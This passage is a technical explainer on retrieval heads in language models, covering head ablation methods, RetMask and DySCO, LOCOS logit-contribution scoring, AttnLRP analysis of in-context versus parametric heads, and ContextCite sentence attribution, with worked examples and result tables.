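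Although eight similar tasks share a pool of heads, other tasks can rely on partly different ones. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared retrieval scores across a wider range of tasks. The heads for question answering overlapped much less with those that find the number of a document to cite, and least with those that attend to the text of an insight within a document. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process sound and video. These models use largely the same heads to retrieve a string of digits whether it is read aloud or shown on a screen, but a partly different set for a different kind of target. The heads a model needs can therefore give some information about the kind of thing it retrieved, but not about where it found it.

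### Training a model against an impaired copy of itself

If retrieval heads matter as much as these experiments suggest, strengthening them should improve a model. *From Interpretability to Performance*, by Ma and Okazaki, describes a training method called RetMask that attempts this in three steps:

1. Compute every head's retrieval score and zero the outputs of the heads above a threshold. This disables 40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 79 in Qwen3-8B.
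2. Give the same prompts to the intact model and the impaired one, and collect both answers.
3. Train the intact model to prefer its own answer to the impaired model's.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse answers. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

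Here $\pi$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability the original model assigned to it, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a setting. At the start of training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

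Ma and Okazaki trained a model on nearly 300,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and tested it on HELMET, a benchmark with seven kinds of long-context task. To check whether the choice of heads mattered, they trained other copies with rejected answers from different sources. These are the average scores at 128,000 tokens.

| Source of the rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
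| None (before training) | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Model with retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 45.62 |
| Model with other heads masked | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |
| The intact model's own weaker answers | 46.05 | 44.49 |

RetMask raised Llama's score by 2.28 points, but training with rejected answers from a smaller model produced half of that gain. Masking retrieval heads scored about 1.2 points higher than the best alternative in the table for Llama and 0.1 points higher for Qwen3, and each figure comes from a single training run. Another control masked heads chosen at random from the whole model. It has two published scores for Qwen3, 45.86 and 45.37, and the first is higher than RetMask's.

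The Llama results are more convincing when broken down by task. The score for re-ranking passages by relevance rose from 13.73 to 18.16, but fell in both controls that masked other heads. The score for writing with citations rose 70%, from 3.09 to 5.25, but remained very low. Two versions of Olmo-3-7B also improved at every length tested, by up to 1.8 points for the ordinary version and less than 0.7 for the version that reasons before answering.

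The training changed the intended heads. In Llama, the retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the rest. The prompts averaged 64 tokens, so the gain at 128,000 tokens came without any training on long texts. The impaired model makes retrieval errors even on prompts this short. When asked to introduce the company Chengdu Push Biotechnology, it left out the company's name and described the city of Chengdu as a chemical hub.

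### Raising attention while the model answers

*DySCO*, a method by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, needs no training. It uses retrieval heads to find relevant tokens as the model answers, then makes every head attend more to those tokens.

The idea came from Qwen3-8B's failure on a simple task. The researchers gave the model a long list of links between nodes and asked it to trace a path from one node to another. Each node on the path had only one outgoing link, so every step was a lookup. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from above 90% to about 20%. In most steps, the query-focused retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but the attention on it had dropped sharply.

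For each token of the answer, DySCO does the following:

1. It runs the model only as far as the middle layers, where most retrieval heads are, and averages the attention weights of a small set of them (16 in one comparison). It then blends the result with the previous step's scores, giving the new scores a weight of 0.6 and the old ones 0.4.
2. It selects the highest-scoring tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens.
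3. It runs the whole model and, in every head, adds $\log b$ to the selected tokens' scores before the softmax, where $b$ is a number greater than 1.

Adding $\log b$ to a score multiplies its exponential by $b$. If the selected tokens held a share $s$ of a head's attention, their new share is

$$\frac{bs}{bs + 1 - s}$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $b = 4$, for example, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

At 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of multi-step questions about long realistic texts, and by 3.5 points on CLIPPER, a test of whether models can judge if claims about whole books are true. It also gained 3.5 points on MRCR, which requires finding one conversation among many similar ones, but Ye and colleagues had used MRCR to choose the method's settings. All three gains are relative to YaRN, a standard way of extending a model's context window. The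 extra pass adds about 60% to the computation for each new token, but only 4% to 6% to the total when a model writes 8,000 tokens about a 128,000-token text, because processing the text takes most of the computation.

Two variants of the method tested which parts of it matter. One used randomly chosen heads to select the tokens. The other used retrieval heads but selected the tokens only once, at the start.

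| Qwen3-8B | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Path tracing, 16,000 tokens | InfBench multiple choice, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
| DySCO with random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| DySCO with a fixed selection | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |

On path tracing, nearly all the benefit depended on using retrieval heads and updating the selection at each step. On the other two benchmarks, random heads gave close to half the benefit. At 32,000 tokens, the full method raised Qwen3-8B's path-tracing score only from 1 to 2, but it raised the larger Qwen3-32B's from 21 to 33.

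These gains are good evidence that retrieval heads locate useful text. They are weaker evidence about what information those heads pass on, because DySCO also redirects all the other heads, and any of them could carry the information into the answer.

### From damage to function

Head ablation shows that a model does worse without certain heads, but not what those heads contribute. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four findings that researchers often treat as one: removing a head worsens performance, the head's activity contains information about the task, restoring that activity recovers performance, and moving it into another prompt also moves the computation.

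One of Quirke's cases involves sums with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing five heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which cuts its probability to about 15% of its original value. The reduction on any other type of prompt was at most 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activity over the prompt undid 82% of the loss. Quirke then copied the heads' activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. Copying from a prompt that required the same computation as the target raised it more, by 1.338. So although the leading head performs time arithmetic by the usual standards, the transfer had moved general context rather than the operation of adding.

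None of the heads Quirke tested passed this last test cleanly, although the full version covered only about eight of the 15 model-task combinations. The study concerned arithmetic, comparisons and dates, not long-context retrieval, but the same gap in the argument exists for retrieval heads. A necessary head might fetch the year from page 212 of the water report or keep track of the question, and masking it would ruin the answer in both cases.

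The results also depend on how a head is disabled. The simplest method is to set its output to zero, but many heads write a roughly constant vector, and later layers adapt to it. Suppose a head adds 5.0 to some entry of the residual stream on most prompts and 5.5 when it has found a relevant sentence. Zeroing the head changes that entry by 5.5, although only 0.5 of the change is related to the sentence. Mean replacement, which substitutes the head's average output over many prompts, removes only the 0.5. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing can push later components outside the range of inputs they normally receive, so removing even an irrelevant head may do harm.

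Zeroing heads and replacing them with their means sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K lowered the score by 40.6%, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3%, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), by contrast, mean replacement often failed to distinguish between groups of heads, and the researchers treated the effects of zeroing as evidence only that a model needs a head when that head is completely removed. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared several replacements and found that the least harmful one varied from model to model.

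Mean replacement can make a necessary head look unnecessary in needle tests. If every prompt in the average contains the same needle, the average output may still carry the needle's content. The average therefore has to cover prompts with different answers.

Even zeroing a head is easy to get wrong, because a head's output passes through a matrix that mixes it with the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Zeroing the matching entries after that step removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with the correct procedure on a copying task. The importance scores from the two procedures had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

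A control group of random heads rules out the possibility that removing any heads would do the same damage, but it does not rule out an effect of depth. Retrieval heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so random heads from the whole model differ from them in position as well as function. Drawing the random heads from the same layers removes this difference. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* used 1,000 random draws for both kinds of control group, and selected heads on one set of examples before testing them on another. The top five heads had far larger effects than either control group, but the evidence that they were specific to the copying task was not robust.

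Ablating heads only at selected positions can also narrow down why retrieval fails. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to retrieve a particular record from a list, and the researchers zeroed heads only from a chosen query position onwards. The models therefore processed the earlier text normally, so the damage had to arise while they were using that text. A Qwen model got 10.9% of the answers right with 128 selected heads zeroed, compared with 98.1% with 128 random heads zeroed. A Gemma model got 44.7% right with eight selected heads zeroed, compared with 87.9% with eight random heads zeroed.

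Masking a head can make it look less important than it is, because other heads may compensate for the loss. If two heads both copy the year into the answer, masking either one may change nothing, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ma and Okazaki suspect that compensation explains why RetMask helped Llama-3.1 most. In that model, retrieval ability is concentrated in a few heads, so masking them produces clearly worse answers to train against. In Qwen3 and Olmo-3, the ability is more spread out, so the remaining heads can make up for more of the loss. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the evidence comes from only four models.

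Masking retrieval heads can damage other abilities too, which makes the heads look more specialised in long-context retrieval than they are. Ma and Okazaki masked growing numbers of Llama-3.1's top retrieval heads and tested it on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that do not involve searching a long document. The model's score fell from about 50% to below 10% when more than 60 heads were masked. On other tasks, the masked model's answers sometimes broke a required format, or chose one option and then argued for another. A model without these heads fails to follow short prompts and its own reasoning, so a failed needle test with that many heads masked could reflect a general breakdown. The best protection against this error is to test unrelated tasks alongside retrieval and to mask few enough heads that the model can still do those tasks.

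### Why a necessary head does not identify the passage

The heads a model needs to report when the reservoir closed may be just as necessary for answering other questions about the water report. The shared pool in the filings study suggests that they often are. Masking them would have the same effect if the year had been on page 3.

This result does not show that page 212 supplied the answer, even though the head attended to it. A head that is necessary on average may not be necessary for this particular answer, which may come from parametric knowledge even while the head attends to the sentence. In the path-tracing experiment, retrieval heads usually ranked the correct link highly even at lengths where the model mostly chose a wrong one, so a user who followed the heads would often have arrived at a different link from the one the model chose.

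Masking the head during this one answer and measuring how far the probability of "2019" falls would show whether the head mattered here. The source of the year would remain uncertain, because a head's output is a weighted sum over every position it attends to. If the head puts half its attention on page 212 and a third on a summary on page 3 that also gives the year, masking it removes both contributions at once, and the answer fails in the same way whichever page the year came from.

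## Measuring what a head contributes to the answer

Researchers can split a head's output into the terms that come from each position, instead of masking the whole output. For the water report, they can calculate how much the head's term from page 212 raises the logit of "2019" and compare that with the effect of the term from the summary on page 3. This calculation takes into account the content of the head's output as well as which positions the head attends to.

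### Why equal attention can carry different information

Two heads can put the same weight on the same token and still produce different outputs, because each head has its own matrices for turning a token's vector into an output. Elhage and colleagues call the part of a head that determines where it attends the query-key circuit, and the part that determines what it writes the output-value circuit. They also described a thought experiment that separates the two by running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights held fixed. In their attention-only models, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so the contributions from different positions add together.

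Attention alone is a good guide to what a copying head writes, since attending to a word raises that word's probability. Elhage and colleagues estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were copying heads. In slightly larger models, however, they often saw heads that picked up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose the right pronoun. A head of each type could give "Inspectors" in the water report the same attention weight, but the copying head would make "Inspectors" more likely, while the other would make "they" more likely.

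### Questions that share no words with the needle

The difference between reading and writing should matter most when a model cannot find the answer by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a needle test of the same name for this situation. In one example, the needle is that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The needle and the question share no useful words, so the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden.

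This is still hard for small open models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task in the same comparison, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over those lengths.

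NoLiMa does not fully test non-literal retrieval, because the answer, "Yuki", appears in the needle. Once a model has worked out which sentence it needs, a head could produce the answer by copying the name. Copying would not be enough if the needle said "2019" and the correct answer were "the 2010s".

### From attention weight to logit contribution

Gema and colleagues presented Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) at ICML 2026. Suppose a model is about to output token $y$, and a head puts attention weight $\alpha_j$ on position $j$. The head multiplies the value at that position, $v_j$, by its output matrix $W_O$ and scales the result by $\alpha_j$, so position $j$ contributes $\alpha_j W_O v_j$ to the head's output.

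The model also has a vector $u_y$ for every token in its vocabulary. It computes the token's logit as the dot product of $u_y$ with the final residual-stream vector. The head's logit contribution from position $j$ is the dot product of $u_y$ with the head's term:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \,(u_y \cdot W_O v_j)$$

Attention-based scores use only the attention weight $\alpha_j$. The factor in brackets measures how far the head's output points towards the answer, and it can be large, zero or negative regardless of the weight.

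Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a needle that places Yuki near the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is "Yuki". Head A puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" and contributes about 0 to the logit of "Yuki". Head B puts only 0.08 there and contributes 1.3. Their example omits the step from weight to contribution, so the table shows it with made-up two-entry vectors, where $u_y$ for "Yuki" is (3, 1).

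| Head | Attention weight | Output before weighting | Dot product with (3, 1) | Logit contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | (−2, 6) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.08 | (5, 1.25) | 16.25 | 1.3 |

An attention-based score would choose head A and LOCOS would choose head B. If the 1.3 reached the output unchanged, it would multiply the odds of "Yuki" by about 3.7.

Head B can read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki" because an earlier head may have already copied the name into the landmark's vector, since both are in the same sentence. Head B would then be passing on information that started a few words away.

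### Comparing the needle with the rest of the text

Some heads promote an answer wherever they look, for instance because they favour common words. To screen these out, LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the head can attend to $N$ positions, the score at one step is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

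The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. In a hypothetical example, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token context contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute a total of 58.3, which scales down to 58.3 × 12 / 2,988, or 0.23. Subtracting this from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5 at this step.

The rest of the text contributes in total more than 12 times as much as the needle, even though this is supposed to be a strong retrieval head. The needle stands out only because its contribution is concentrated in a few tokens, so a method that compared chapters by total contribution could miss it.

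A head's final score is its average score over every step at which the model outputs a correct answer token, using only trials where the model recovered more than half of the answer's words. Calculating it takes one run of the model per trial. Finding heads this way requires knowing where the needle is, but calculating the contribution $\phi_j$ does not. In principle, anyone with access to a model's weights could add up $\phi_j$ over each sentence of the water report for whatever answer the model gave.

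Gema and colleagues also worked out when attention is enough to rank heads. Their score gives the same ranking as the exact-match retrieval score if each head writes the word it attends to and concentrates its attention on one position, and if the vectors for different words are nearly perpendicular. These conditions are plausible for plain copying, which helps explain why exact matching works well on ordinary needle tests.

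### Ablating the heads that write the answer

Gema and colleagues tested the method on six models: Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion) and OLMo-3.1 (32 billion). They scored the heads on NoLiMa texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, shorter than the water report, and then ablated the highest-scoring heads on 800 other trials.

One ablation replaces a head's query with its average query over 50 trials. The head then attends almost evenly across the text, regardless of its content. The ablation does not change the head's value and output matrices, so it disrupts where the head attends but not how the head turns what it attends to into output.

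The damage was measured with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both the model's answer and the correct answer. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Exact matching on an ordinary needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Exact matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

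When the 50 LOCOS heads, about 4% of the model's heads, were ablated, the model never produced a word of the right answer. Ablating random heads left its score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the LOCOS heads also reduced the scores of four of the other five models to nearly zero, and that of Qwen3-32B to 0.077.

Exact matching nearly stops working as a detector on NoLiMa, where the best head scores 0.03, compared with 0.97 on an ordinary needle test. Gema and colleagues attribute the drop to heads attending to words other than the answer. Some of the drop may come from the original formula, which would give a score of only 0.17 to a head that perfectly copied a two-token answer from a 12-token needle.

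### How much the writing term adds

Unlike exact matching, LOCOS measures what a head writes and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate these two differences, Gema and colleagues built an attention-only control that makes the same comparison with $\alpha_j$ in place of $\phi_j$. The control gives a head credit for attending to any part of the needle, whether or not the attended word matches the answer.

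| Model | Heads ablated | ROUGE-L, LOCOS heads | ROUGE-L, attention-only heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

In Gemma-3-12B, too, ablating the heads LOCOS selected did more damage than ablating those selected by attention alone. The two methods did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the attention-selected heads did more damage, with either 20 or 50 heads removed.

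Much of the improvement over exact matching did not require measuring what heads write. In Qwen3-8B, going from exact matching to the attention-only control lowered the score after ablation from 0.292 to 0.148, and adding the writing term lowered it to zero. The second drop might have been larger if the score could have fallen below zero. Gema and colleagues conclude that the writing term mainly makes the method more reliable across models. These results fit that conclusion better than the claim that attention misses the important heads.

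### The circularity objection

LOCOS picks heads because they raise the logit of the correct answer, so we would expect disabling them to lower that logit. This could happen even if the heads retrieved nothing.

Gema and colleagues respond by ablating the 50 heads with the lowest scores, all of which are negative. They interpret a negative score as a sign that a head promotes the answer mainly from positions outside the needle. If ablating any answer-promoting heads were enough to reduce performance, ablating these should reduce it too. But in all six models, performance stayed close to what it was when random heads were ablated.

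This is weaker evidence than it looks. A head also gets a negative score if it attends to the needle and pushes the answer's logit down, as the paper notes in its derivation, and we would not expect disabling such a head to harm the answer. The ablation also spreads a head's attention evenly, so a head that already drew small contributions from all over the text might keep most of them.

The tests on other tasks are better evidence against the objection. The researchers asked the models which country a city belongs to, asked them 100 questions about popular subjects, and gave them sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed near its original level with the LOCOS heads ablated. The models could still produce names and numbers from parametric knowledge or calculation, so the ablation had not broken their general ability to answer.

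To compare methods, Gema and colleagues subtracted the relative fall in accuracy on the control tasks from the relative fall on NoLiMa, so falls of 5% and 100% would give a difference of 0.95. LOCOS had the highest peak difference in every model. A method that barely affects NoLiMa cannot score well on this measure, however selective it is, so the comparison partly repeats the earlier result. The control tasks are also short and easy, so they could miss the kind of damage that Ma and Okazaki found on harder mathematics.

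### Literal retrieval and longer chains of facts

The LOCOS heads contribute to more than non-literal retrieval. Ablating them also reduced scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, although NoLiMa scores fell faster in all six. Some of the heads probably serve both tasks, since both require the model to find the right sentence.

Gema and colleagues then tried two benchmarks they had not used to choose the heads. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. BABILong hides a simple story in a long text and asks about its outcome. In one example, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, grabs it again and walks to the kitchen, and the model has to say where the football is. The story mentions many rooms, so the hard part is choosing which name to copy.

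With 50 LOCOS heads ablated, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the results were mixed:

- Ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight combinations and did more damage than the alternatives in six.
- Ablating random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11.
- On MuSiQue, exact-match heads mattered more than LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.
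- On BABILong, ablating exact-match heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, whereas ablating LOCOS heads lowered it in all six.

MuSiQue answers often copy names from the text, so it makes sense that literal copying heads would matter there. The results don't support using a single list of retrieval heads for every kind of question. Someone tracing an answer would first need to know whether the model copied it or inferred it.

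### The assumption of a direct path to the output

The formula for $\phi_j$ treats a head's output as if it went straight to the final step, where the model converts a vector into logits. In reality, every later layer can change its effect. Gema and colleagues identify three sources of error:

- The model rescales the residual stream before computing logits. This changes the size of the contributions but has little effect on how heads rank at a given step.
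- Later heads may amplify a contribution or cancel it.
- Later feed-forward networks may turn something that does not resemble the answer into the answer. If a head writes "Paris" and a later network converts this into "France", the head gets no credit for "France".

These errors grow with the number of layers after the head, so the score could favour heads near the output. In all three Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads were in the last quarter of the layers. In Gemma-3-12B, they ranged from the first layer to the last.

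The researchers checked Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, a set of learned linear maps that translate vectors from each layer into the model's final prediction. The lens can correct for rescaling and for some of what later heads do, but not for the nonlinear steps in feed-forward networks. The high-scoring heads were still in the later layers, and only two new ones appeared, both in layer 11.

In Gemma-3-27B, the amount of attention on the needle predicted a head's importance better than either measure of what the head wrote, and the lens correction only partly explained why. The correction closed much of the gap with attention when many heads were ablated. When only a few were, ablating the heads selected with the correction did less damage than ablating those selected by the uncorrected score.

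Activation patching avoids the assumption. The researchers copied one head's activity from a run with the needle into a run where they had removed or scrambled it, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose relative to that of the strongest competing answer. This takes an extra run for every head, about 100 times as much computation as LOCOS, so they tried it on only two models. Like LOCOS, it favoured heads in the upper layers, but its top ten heads included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

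That overlap is greater than chance would produce, but too small for a high LOCOS score to prove that a particular head matters. Gema and colleagues recommend reading their list as a group of heads that are important together. Patching can also miss important heads, because a head that works alongside several others may add little when restored alone.

### Separating context from memory

Another way to account for the later layers is to start from the answer and work backwards. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) does this with AttnLRP, which divides the answer's logit among the components that produced it, one layer at a time. Each component's share is called its relevance. If a value has been assigned 8 units of relevance and its two inputs added 3 and 1 to it, the basic rule gives them 6 and 2. AttnLRP has special rules for nonlinear steps and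 computes relevance for all heads in a single backward pass.

The researchers used it to find out which heads draw on the text and which supply knowledge stored in the model's parameters. They studied instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their main dataset, NQ-Swap, pairs real search questions with passages in which a false answer replaces the correct one. In their example, a passage calls Mike Tyson a firefighter. The model's answer shows whether it used the passage ("firefighter") or its memory ("boxer").

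For each head $h$, they added up the positive relevance of its output, $R_h$, in two situations. In the open-book one, the model had the altered passage and gave the false answer, $y_{\text{false}}$. In the closed-book one, it had no passage and gave the true answer, $y_{\text{true}}$. The head's score is the difference between the averages:

$$D_h = \text{mean}_{\text{open}}\, R_h(y_{\text{false}}) - \text{mean}_{\text{closed}}\, R_h(y_{\text{true}})$$

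They called the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest scores parametric heads. Each group made up 10% to 15% of a model's heads.

Zeroing the heads showed that the groups have different functions. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 heads of the relevant type reduced recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced, by 14% to 64% depending on the test, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Removing parametric heads did little harm when the model had a passage, and made it slightly more likely to follow altered passages. The heads had similar effects on TriviaQA, a question set that the researchers had not used to select the heads.

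Attention was again a less efficient way to choose heads. Zeroing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as zeroing 100 heads chosen with Wu and colleagues' exact-match method. This agrees with the LOCOS results, which came from different models and a different measure of influence. But the comparison favored the in-context heads, because the researchers selected them on question answering.

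Removing in-context heads hurt answers even when there was no passage to read. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of these heads process the question, so they measured how much of each head's relevance went to the question's words and how much went to the answer's words in the passage. Relevance for the question peaked in the middle layers, and relevance for the answer peaked later. They called the heads that ranked highest for the question "task heads" and those that ranked highest for the answer "retrieval heads".

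### Changing an answer through its heads

To test these roles, Kahardipraja and colleagues tried to make the heads produce particular answers. They collected the birth dates, birthplaces, education and occupations of 4,255 people and had Llama write a short biography of each.

For task heads, the researchers recorded the heads' outputs when a biography ended with a question such as "At which date was he born?" They then inserted these outputs, at two to three times their original strength, into another person's biography that had no question. For parametric heads, they recorded outputs from the start of a sentence about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. In an illustrative example, outputs recorded at "Albert Einstein was born on" make a model give Mike Tyson's occupation as physicist.

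In the experiment on retrieval heads, the title of a famous poem was placed in a biography and the heads were forced to attend to it. The table gives recall of the intended answer, with recall for random heads in brackets.

| Heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
| Parametric | 38.8 (6.7) | 44.0 (13.0) | 34.8 (6.8) |
| Retrieval | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

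The task-head experiment is a version of the transfer test that Quirke's arithmetic heads failed. Inserting the task heads' outputs produced the specific attribute requested in the original question, with recall of at least 73% for all four questions in all three models. The parametric heads transferred much less, perhaps because feed-forward networks, which the study did not examine, store much of a model's information about people.

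In the retrieval-head test, the researchers added 5 to the needle's attention scores before the softmax and then multiplied the positive ones by 1,000, which leaves almost no attention for anything else. This shows that these heads write the words they attend to, but not that they would have attended to the right words without the intervention.

### Tracing an answer to its place in the text

Kahardipraja and colleagues then used both heads' attention weights and their outputs to locate an answer's source. For each retrieval head, they measured how strongly its whole output promoted a given token, much as LOCOS does for a single position. They trained a linear classifier on these scores, using 40 heads in Llama and Mistral and 30 in Gemma, to tell whether a token came from the passage or from parametric knowledge. They then multiplied each head's attention weights by its score and its importance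 to the classifier, summed the results across heads, and took the position with the highest total as the predicted source.

| Model | Passage or memory (AUC) | Source found from attention | Source found by AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 84% | 96% |

The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random token from the passage above a random token from memory, so guessing would give 50%. Averaging the heads' attention weights located the source about 10% less often than the weighted sum. Attention from well-chosen heads therefore accounted for most of the accuracy on this task, and measuring what those heads wrote increased it. AttnLRP was more accurate in every model but needs an additional backward pass.

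The localisation task was easy in one respect, because the false answer appears word for word in the passage and the researchers only looked for the position of its first token. A text search would find the same place whenever that token occurred only once, and they did not report how often a search would succeed. The test also provides little evidence about localising answers such as "the 2010s", which have no matching word to search for.

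In every example used to train the classifier, the passage contradicted the model's memory, so each token had one clear origin. If the water report and the model's memory both gave 2019, the classifier would probably attribute the answer to the report, even if deleting page 212 would not have changed the answer.

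## Removing passages to see whether the answer changes

Removing page 212 can test whether it mattered to the answer without a theory of which heads copy or what they write, and the method works for any model whose token probabilities are available. But the water report has perhaps 4,000 sentences, so deleting them one at a time takes about 4,000 runs over a long text. The results can also be ambiguous. If a deletion changes nothing, either the model never used the sentence or something else took its place.

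### How ContextCite estimates the effect of each sentence

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed a method called ContextCite that estimates the effect of every sentence from a few dozen runs. It splits the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences. A removal vector $v$ has one entry per source, with a 1 for each source that stays and a 0 for each one that goes. If $C_v$ is what remains of the context, $Q$ is the question and $R$ is the model's original answer, the quantity of interest is

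$$f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q)$$

The model computes how probable its original answer would have been given the shortened context, without writing a new answer. To attribute one statement in a longer response, ContextCite holds the preceding part of the response fixed and uses only the probability of that statement.

A context of 98 sentences has about $3 \times 10^{29}$ possible removal vectors, so ContextCite samples a few of them and fits a surrogate model to the results:

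1. Draw $n$ removal vectors at random, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model once for each vector and record $f(v)$.
3. Convert each probability $p$ to the logit scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Find the constant $b$ and the weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ for which $b + w_1v_1 + \dots + w_dv_d$ best predicts these values.
5. Use each weight as the score of its source.

The third step uses the logit scale because a sum of weights can be any number, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. This scale also stretches differences near 0 and 1. A rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to the logit, and a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4.

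With 32 runs and 98 unknown weights, many different sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. ContextCite chooses between them with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. If $g(v)$ is the value from step 3, LASSO minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (0.01 in these experiments). The penalty is reasonable only if most sources don't matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by deleting sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages. Only a handful typically changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more, even when the context was long.

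Only a few removals are needed when few sources matter. Suppose the answer depends only on the sentence on page 212. About 16 of 32 random contexts will omit that sentence, and "2019" will be improbable in those and probable in the rest. An irrelevant sentence could be mistaken for it only if the two had similar patterns of presence and absence. The chance that any of 4,000 other sentences has exactly the same pattern is about one in a million. A known result on sparse regression implies that the number of removals needed is $O(k \log d)$, where $k$ is the number of sources that matter and $d$ is the total number of sources. Going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles $\log d$.

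In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, two of which were responsible for the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences at random and plotted the answer's logit, the points formed four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent. Removing both sentences changed the logit by roughly the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate model fitted well.

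### Measuring the quality of attribution scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define two measures of quality, and other studies of context attribution have adopted both. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer when the experimenter deletes the $k$ sources with the highest scores:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{\text{without top } k}, Q)$$

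If deleting the highest-scoring sentence lowers the probability of "2019" from 0.72 to 0.05, the top-1 drop is $\log(0.72/0.05)$, or about 2.7. A method that ranked the sentence about staff pensions first would get a drop of about zero.

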